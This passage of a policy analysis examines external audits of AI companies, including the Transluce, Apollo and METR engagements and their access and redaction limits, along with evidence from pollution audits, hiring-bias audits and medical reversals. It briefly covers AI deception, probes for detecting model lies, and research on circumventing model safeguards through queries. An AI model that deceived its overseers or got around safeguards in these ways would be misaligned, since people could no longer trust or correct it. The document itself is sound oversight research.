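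Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve each staff member.

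Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, Transluce may discover such a risk and not be allowed to tell the public. Its complete findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is also the last body it can appeal to in a dispute about access or redactions.

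To document its conditions, Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare audits on the same headings, something that the word "independent" doesn't allow. The published terms of four engagements already differ widely:

| Engagement | Time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
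| METR on the Hugging Face breach | Three people, six days | Seven agreed questions, no queries to the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | Published 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could say so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and remarks by staff need its confirmation or independent proof |
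| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

### Did the pilot keep the pledge?

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee whose concern management would rather keep quiet is unlikely to start a conversation on those terms.

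Apollo's rules on quoting staff, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), add another obstacle. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. By early December, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

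OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not yet on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both sides could be right, because assessors can have deep access to one training run and no access to most of what an employee sees in a normal week.

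Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI instead presented the pilot as fulfilling the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The same pilot can therefore satisfy "independent external auditors or evaluators" and fall well short of "employee-like access". Mowshowitz is also doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

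Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that all six of the Accord's signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that hires an auditor before the standards exist may also end up writing them with the auditor, which is the kind of conflict Desai warns about.

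### The case for secrecy and the case for access

The companies have serious reasons for restricting auditors. Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Some information can be both dangerous and commercially sensitive. If a report described exactly how a company uses AI to speed up its research, rivals could copy the method. That would hurt the company's profits, and anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast should also count it as a harm to safety.

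Even fairly limited access carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that people can use ordinary queries to reconstruct some features of a model, extract its training data, copy its abilities into another model or get around its safeguards. An evaluator with access to staff and documents could also take a job with a competitor after spending four months with the company's best researchers. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, and its screening of Transluce's staff covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, much as an ordinary employer's screening of a contractor would.

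Evaluators argue that they can't tell in advance what they will need. A company can answer every question honestly and still leave out an important fact because nobody thought to ask about it. Von Arx told NPR that employees help an outside researcher find blind spots. The argument holds even if the company is honest, since its own staff may not know which of their documents matter. But it supports access to people and records more strongly than it supports publishing everything the auditors find.

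Brundage and colleagues think that auditors can get the access they need while the company protects its sensitive information. A company could show its most sensitive material to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise information too sensitive for any outsider to see directly. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full text. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Apollo and METR have already secured one part of this arrangement, the right to tell readers how the restrictions affected their work.

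### How much access does an audit need?

Experiments can address part of this dispute. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how much an auditor gains from three resources. The first is access to the model, which ranges from its answers alone, to the numerical scores behind them, to the activity in its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation). The second is data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make. The third is computing power, represented by the size of the auditor's own analysis tool.

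That tool is a "probe", a small neural network that they train to carry out the audit. They retrain it for each combination of resources and test it on cases it has not seen. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other.

They tried this on three tasks:

- **Estimating unfairness.** The probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of various sizes, and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate.
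- **Detecting manipulation.** The probe had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or had substituted its response to a different input. This task used 1,500 small models.
- **Detecting lies.** The probe had to tell whether a reply from one of four large language models was a lie.

For unfairness, data and computing power mattered more than access. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers:

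gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

An auditor can estimate a model's average behavior more precisely by querying it more, without looking inside it. Suppose a model approves about half of all applicants. With 100 queries, 50 for each of two groups, a simple count estimates the gap in approval rates between the groups with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 queries, the standard error falls to one point.

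Access was decisive for detecting manipulation, and the early hidden layers helped most. A substituted answer can look normal, so more queries may not expose it. But the early layers presumably still carry a lot of information about the input the model actually received, so the probe can detect that this input doesn't match the query. For detecting lies, only the first hidden layer that the researchers opened to the probe was crucial, and more data and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help.

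A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, and the audit might lose very little. More queries would be a poor substitute for that access if an auditor suspected the company of tampering with the answers. Goyal and colleagues want those who set audit standards to consider access, data and computing power together, in light of the audit's purpose.

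The results come from a simplified setting with mostly tiny models, and a better probe might achieve more with the same resources. Above all, the experiments do not cover staff interviews, internal messages or records of how managers made decisions, which are what OpenAI's critics most want. Goyal and colleagues note that the framework could extend to documents and logs, but nobody can yet use it to estimate how much a month of Slack messages would help an auditor.

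### Facts, values and interests

Several of the disagreements are largely about facts, such as whether tests of the final model miss important dangers, as Apollo claims, whether the redacted evidence would speed up Anthropic's competitors, as Anthropic claims, and whether restricted conversations with staff cause auditors to overlook problems. Researchers could investigate the last question by giving one team narrow access and another team broad access to the same company, then comparing what they find. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions, which will provide some weaker evidence.

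Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose all sides agreed that publishing a piece of evidence would let the public check an important conclusion about risk, but would also bring rival companies three months closer to the same capability. Someone who thinks the public has a right to know what risks a company is imposing on it might publish the evidence, while someone who mainly wants to slow the race might withhold it. Experiments on auditors can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how to weigh accountability against slowing the race. Whether to inform the public or only a board or regulator is also partly a question of values.

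The parties' interests affect nearly every other question about an audit, especially who pays, who approves the auditor's staff and who decides on redactions. Companies gain from keeping their methods secret and their failures quiet. Evaluators gain influence from deep access, and assurance firms gain customers if the rules favour accredited auditors. These interests affect how far outsiders can rely on each party's arguments, though they don't show that the arguments are wrong. When Anthropic says that publishing a passage would help its rivals, the claim is plausible, but only people who have seen the passage can judge it.

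Changing who decides would help more with these conflicts than further argument about good faith. Pooled funding would stop an auditor from depending on the company it examines, as Anthropic itself has suggested. A regulator or another body with no stake in the company could read the full report and rule on each redaction. Under the terms of Transluce's pilot, a dispute over redactions goes to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers but is still part of the organisation under examination.

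## Can the wrong kind of audit do harm?

Disputes about access and publication matter for robustness only if companies might adopt a kind of audit that is worse than no audit. If the weakest kind only wasted a little money, a government could require "audits" now and improve them later. But if the kind companies adopt would be worse than no audit under even one plausible worldview, audits are not robustly good.

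### How an audit could leave people worse off

The most obvious danger is false assurance. A company, its customers or a regulator may take a clean report as proof of safety and drop precautions, such as releasing a model in stages rather than to everyone at once. An audit that helps by catching some dangerous models can therefore increase the harm from the ones it misses.

Suppose a dangerous model does harm *H* if there is no audit. An audit catches a share *d* of dangerous models and prevents all the harm they would have done. After a clean report people relax, so a dangerous model that slips through does harm (1 + r)H. The expected harm from a dangerous model is then (1 − d)(1 + r)H, and the audit is worse than none if

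(1 − d)(1 + r) > 1, or equivalently d < r/(1 + r).

If relaxing raises the harm by half (*r* = 0.5), the audit has to catch more than a third of dangerous models to do any good. If relaxing doubles the harm, the audit has to catch more than half. If nobody trusts the audit enough to relax, *r* is 0 and even a very poor audit can't do harm in this way.

An auditor who depends on the company for work or access may overlook faults, which lowers *d*. If the public still believes the auditor is independent, *r* stays high.

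Audits could also do harm without misleading anyone. They take up skilled people's time, so a security team might spend a month answering an auditor's questions instead of fixing security. They give more people access to secrets, which is one reason AI companies restrict what evaluators can see. A weak standard may also block a stronger one, because legislators who have just passed an audit law may consider the problem solved. And an audit rule can discourage companies from looking for problems if publishing a bad result exposes them to lawsuits and not looking carries little risk.

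### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on audit design compared the usual kind of audit with a redesigned one at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, highly polluting plants had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, because audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

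But auditors still had a strong incentive to please their clients. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many measurements. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

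- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

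Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors seemed to be inventing readings that would pass without looking suspicious, since 73% of their particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the readings from the rechecks.

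The approximate figures for all pollutants together show how much the new system changed the auditors' reports:

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to rechecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than the new system attracting better auditors.

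About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old system with very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking that the very high readings were genuine.

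Every plant in the experiment was supposed to have either the old kind of audit or the new kind. The experiment therefore shows that the new kind was better, but not whether the old kind was worse than no audit.

The formula above gives a rough threshold for when the old audits would have done harm. Under the old system, auditors reported at most 35% of the readings that were really over the limit (15.5 out of 44.3). Even if reporting a violation had always ended it, the audits would have been worse than none if false clean reports had increased the harm from missed violations by more than about 54%. Under the new system, auditors reported up to 86% of violations, so the harm from the rest would have had to grow about sevenfold for the audits to be worse than none.

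Such an increase seems unlikely under the old system, because the regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement, gave most of them only a cursory review, and kept inspecting plants itself. The audits were therefore probably a waste of money rather than a danger. They could have done real damage if the regulator had believed them and cut back its own inspections.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each would achieve alone, and they doubt that some would work without the others. For instance, if a central pool paid the fees but plants still chose their auditors, plants could still pick lenient ones. The same problem could arise with AI evaluators. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding to paying them directly, but that would not make them fully independent if each company could still decide which evaluators to let in.

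Rechecks would be harder to copy in AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its developers, so two competent, honest teams might disagree.

### Bias audits in New York City

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to assess candidates must have an independent auditor examine them every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tools. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates

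impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

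A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use.

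An employer might also have no audit on its website because it used no such tool, had never heard of the law or was still looking for an auditor. Or it might have posted an audit on an obscure page, deliberately or not. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

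The audits that employers did publish looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

Employers had a financial reason to withhold bad results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in an expensive discrimination case. If employers tend to withhold such results, the public record will be misleading even when every auditor is honest and accurate.

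Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits published by early November 2024. When they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown, they found that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selects 20 of them. If all 100 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 110 out of 300, or about 37%, and the ratio would fall to 0.73.

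Gerchick and colleagues also note that early news reports said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Anyone who believed this would have trusted the tools too much, but nobody seems to have measured whether employers or applicants became less careful as a result. The audits themselves are unlikely to have reassured applicants, since even trained students could seldom find one.

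In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. The agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors.

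The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is not very reassuring, because it relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and most complaints may not have been reaching it. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

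Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Passing a weak law in 2021 evidently didn't stop the city from returning to the subject, though it may have delayed stronger rules.

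Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. One employer told them it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York. This might have helped or harmed applicants, depending on whether the people who replaced the tools were less biased, and no law requires employers to audit people.

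### Have AI evaluations helped the companies?

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction think outside evaluations of AI models have done more harm than good. The evaluators they criticize include METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The campaigners' first complaint is that a test makes nobody safer unless someone has to act on the result. Evaluators were counting on governments to require outside tests and make companies respond to worrying findings. The campaigners knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block or postpone a release. They think the money and talent that went into evaluations should have gone into campaigning for laws to stop dangerous development.

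The campaigners also object that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. An evaluator looks for signs that a model is dangerous, and the company can proceed if the evaluator finds none. The campaigners think companies should have to prove their work is safe, because leading researchers have warned that it could kill everyone. The AI Security Institute itself says its evaluations aren't meant to designate any system as safe. A related worry is that an accurate finding, such as that a current model can't yet cause a certain kind of catastrophe, may make legislators worry too little about the next model.

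Finally, the campaigners doubt that evaluators are independent, because companies control evaluators' access to models and staff move between companies and evaluators. An evaluator may therefore hesitate to criticise a company, and the public may take the evaluator's silence as a sign that there is no problem.

Defenders of evaluations reply that relevant laws do exist, including in the European Union and California, and that evaluators helped to bring them about. They also point out that legislators can't easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. If competent evaluators already exist, a new law only has to make their work compulsory. Drug regulation in the United States developed similarly, with a weak standard that seems to have prepared the way for a stronger one. Manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs were both safe and effective until 1962, when a public scandal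 led legislators to strengthen a system that earlier, weaker laws had created.

The defenders reply that evaluators did not place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. In common-law countries, a company can generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so anyone who wants a restriction already has to persuade legislators. On independence, they say that people also move between banks and financial regulators because expertise is scarce, and that critics should judge evaluators by their conduct rather than their acquaintances. This is fair to individuals, but it doesn't remove the pressure on an organisation that needs a company's permission to do its work.

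In 2026, METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack were alarming, and its November assessment of Anthropic added to people's concern about automated AI research. These cases count against the idea that evaluations mainly reassure people.

The complaint about wasted effort is harder to settle, because it depends on what the evaluators and their funders would otherwise have achieved. Someone who thinks a ban on dangerous AI was achievable may see evaluations as a serious distraction, while someone who thinks a ban was politically impossible may see them as the best available preparation for regulation. The two can agree about everything the evaluators did and still disagree about whether the overall effect was good.

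The complaints also support different remedies. A stronger audit could be the answer if the problem is that nobody has to act on the findings or that companies control access. Only the arguments about wasted effort and the burden of proof would still count against independent evaluations with legal force.

### Harm, ineffectiveness and conjecture

No study described here shows that an audit left people worse off than no audit would have. The closest evidence of harm concerns another kind of disclosure in hiring, employers' diversity statements, which involve no auditor. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that these statements can discourage minority applicants. The statements can also increase discrimination by encouraging applicants to reveal information that a biased recruiter then uses against them.

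There is much stronger evidence that audits can be ineffective. Gujarat's old audits produced many false readings. New York's law led to few public audits, and enforcement missed most of the potential problems in them. Better incentives made Gujarat's audits much more accurate, so the earlier failure there is an argument against the old design rather than against auditing.

The claims that AI audits draw effort away from better safeguards, leak dangerous secrets or block stronger rules are still conjecture. There is more evidence that audits can give false assurance. The Gujarat experiment showed that when companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors can give clean reports to plants that are breaking the law. It did not show that anyone became less careful because of those reports, and nobody has yet measured how much less careful AI companies, customers or regulators become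 after a clean audit.

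## How have widely endorsed measures fared when they were tested?

Hardly anyone has compared AI companies that adopted a safety practice with similar companies that did not, so we don't yet know how often experts are right about such measures. Medicine and social policy have a longer record. Professionals in both fields have often adopted a measure because the argument for it was convincing, and researchers tested it in randomised trials only years later.

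### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats. An extra beat can trigger the breakdown in ventricular rhythm that usually causes sudden death, so suppressing the beats seemed bound to save lives. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that doctors often prescribed the drugs for this purpose. *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators* describes clinicians' optimism about a preventive treatment they could give to a large group of patients at fairly low risk.

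Nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths. In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study that gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the pilot was too small to show any effect on mortality. The institute then ran a much larger trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

Patients in CAST had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They first tried one or more of three drugs, and about a quarter of them did not continue past this stage. In the rest, a drug suppressed the extra beats, and the trial randomly assigned these patients to take either that drug or a placebo. So every patient assigned to a drug had already shown the effect that was expected to save lives.

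In 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* gives the final count, after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died. The drugs therefore seem to have killed about 37 people, or one in 20 of those who took them. Two-thirds of the deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients were at only moderate risk of such a death. The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, but soon had to stop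 it too, because more patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it.

An earlier trial, run in 1980, had produced some evidence of the danger. Researchers gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on the placebo. As *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts, the researchers still concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", adding that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. They did not publish the trial until 1993.

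### How a plausible mechanism misled doctors

The conclusion about lorcainide was correct, since the drug did suppress irregular heartbeats. The error was to treat that effect as if it were the outcome that mattered. A simple formula separates the two:

lives saved = (a × b) + c

Here *a* is how far the drug suppresses extra beats, *b* is how many lives each unit of suppression saves, and *c* is the drug's effect on survival by any other route, which is negative if it kills people. Doctors had measured *a*. They inferred *b* because patients with more extra beats died more often, but a badly damaged heart could cause both the beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would save few lives. Nobody had a good measurement of *c*. These drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, which can set off a fatal rhythm in scarred muscle.

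In DiGiovanni's terms, *b* concerns outcome robustness and *c* concerns implementation robustness. Similar gaps exist for AI audits. Someone could show that auditors find more faults than a company's own staff without knowing how many accidents this prevents or how much harm the audits do by making people less careful.

Doctors later made a similar mistake about CAST itself. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended its finding of harm to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

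### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who had been in trouble or seemed likely to be. The prisoners shouted at the teenagers and described prison life in brutal detail to frighten them away from crime. A 1978 documentary about the meetings, *Scared Straight!*, won an Academy Award, and more than 30 American jurisdictions set up similar programmes. The programmes were cheap and easy to understand, and most of the teenagers in the film appeared to have stayed out of trouble.

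The criminologist James Finckenauer tested the Rahway programme by comparing teenagers who attended with others who did not. Of the 46 who attended, 41% committed new offences, compared with 11% of the 35 who did not. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) later reviewed nine trials of such programmes, with 946 teenagers, and could pool the results of seven. The odds of a new offence were 1.68 times as high for those who attended, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30% of teenagers would otherwise have reoffended, about 42% would have done so after attending.

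The trials were small and old, and nobody is sure why the visits backfired. Scared Straight is also weaker evidence about expert opinion than CAST, because its supporters were mainly judges, police officers, politicians and television viewers, and many criminologists had doubts. But it shows that a short, well-meant programme that looks harmless can make things worse.

### How often do trials contradict accepted practice?

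CAST and Scared Straight are famous because they went wrong, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. It counted a "reversal" whenever the practice was no better than a lesser treatment. By that standard, 146 articles reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

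Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, used a larger set of trials and also checked each apparent reversal against systematic reviews of the same question, dropping 19 that the reviews contradicted. A similar count for cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, covers 2009 to 2018. The three counts give very different rates:

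| Count | Trials of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Neither 40% nor 13% is a sound estimate of the chance that an endorsed AI measure will fail, because researchers choose what to test. They have little reason to run a trial of a practice that nobody doubts, such as setting broken bones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless, and researchers test 60% of the useless ones and 10% of the others. They will run 60 trials of useless practices and 90 of useful ones, so 40% of their trials will find a useless practice, although only 10% of all practices are useless. Leading journals may also be more likely to publish surprising results, which would raise the share further.

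Herrera-Perez and colleagues also defined "established" broadly. They counted a practice if guidelines recommended it or if they could prove that doctors used it outside research, even if its use was not widespread. Many of the practices on their list may never have had close to 98% support.

A reversal does not necessarily mean that a measure was harmful. National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings got a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who did not, so the stockings made almost no difference. They also caused adverse events, which occurred in 5% of the patients who wore them and 1% of the rest. Someone who had asked only whether stockings were worth trying might not have seen any downside.

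On the other hand, doctors usually have more evidence than AI policy experts do. A new drug has normally been tested in the laboratory and in small trials before it becomes standard treatment, and doctors see thousands of patients with the same disease. Nobody has comparable experience of auditing AI companies. This makes it hard to say whether endorsed AI measures would fail more or less often than the medical practices did.

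### How well do experts predict effects?

Doctors in the 1980s did not record how many lives they expected the drugs to save. More recently, researchers have tested experts' judgement more fairly by asking them for numerical forecasts before showing them the results of an experiment.

Experts made good forecasts in *Predicting Experimental Results*, a 2018 study by the economists DellaVigna and Pope. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys as often as they could for ten minutes. Different groups had different incentives, such as payment for each set of key presses, a donation to charity or information about how others had done. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to predict the average score for each of the other 15. Average scores across the groups ranged from about 1,500 to 2,200 points. The experts' mean forecast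 for each group was off by only 94 points on average, and these mean forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the real scores.

That average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, whose own forecasts missed by 169 points on average. Senior and frequently cited experts did no better than the others. These figures also permit a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between experts' errors. If the typical size of an error is proportional to the square root of its variance, then

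(1 + 207ρ)/208 ≈ (94/169)² ≈ 0.31,

which gives a ρ of about 0.3. The 208 experts therefore carried about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and a panel of 20 would have done almost as well. At least one of their shared errors is easy to identify. On average they expected a tiny payment to put people off, and predicted about 1,660 points for that group, but the workers scored about 1,880. The value of ρ may well be different for AI policy, but 0.3 is at least a measured figure from a group of experts who forecast separately.

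Experts did much worse in a large exercise study. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes at once on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists had worked in small teams to design the programmes, which aimed to get people to go to the gym more often. Weekly visits increased significantly under 45% of the programmes, by between 9% and 27%. The best one offered a small bonus to people who came back after missing a workout. Only 8% of the programmes had an effect that was still detectable after the four weeks.

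Milkman and colleagues then asked professors of public health, practitioners of applied behavioural science and laypeople to predict the results. Their forecasts were almost unrelated to which programmes worked best, and on average they overestimated the benefit about ninefold. Such an overestimate can reverse a recommendation, because a measure whose predicted benefit would easily outweigh its downsides may do more harm than good if the actual benefit is a ninth as large.

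Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of the gap. The key-pressing experts had three real results to calibrate their forecasts, and they were comparing incentives as different as good pay and a thank-you. The gym programmes were all fairly similar packages of reminders and small rewards, and with about 1,100 people in each, chance would have made the ranking less reliable. Choosing between versions of an AI audit looks more like the gym study, because the versions share a basic idea, the forecaster has few past results to work from, and whether the audit works may depend on details.

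### Two tests of AI safety researchers

In August 2026 two teams published tests that involved AI safety researchers, though both mainly wanted to learn what AI systems could do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents proposed, tested and improved training methods over up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for reducing seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours.

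The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the AI agents could learn from each attempt. The AI figure is also the best of about 150 methods, so it somewhat overstates how well that method works.

Each human researcher had chosen the failure they felt most confident of reducing, and a second expert had approved every idea as technically sound. Yet on three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count. An idea scored zero unless it improved every one of several benchmarks, so some of these ideas may have been partly useful. Still, approval by two specialists was a poor guarantee that a method would work as first described.

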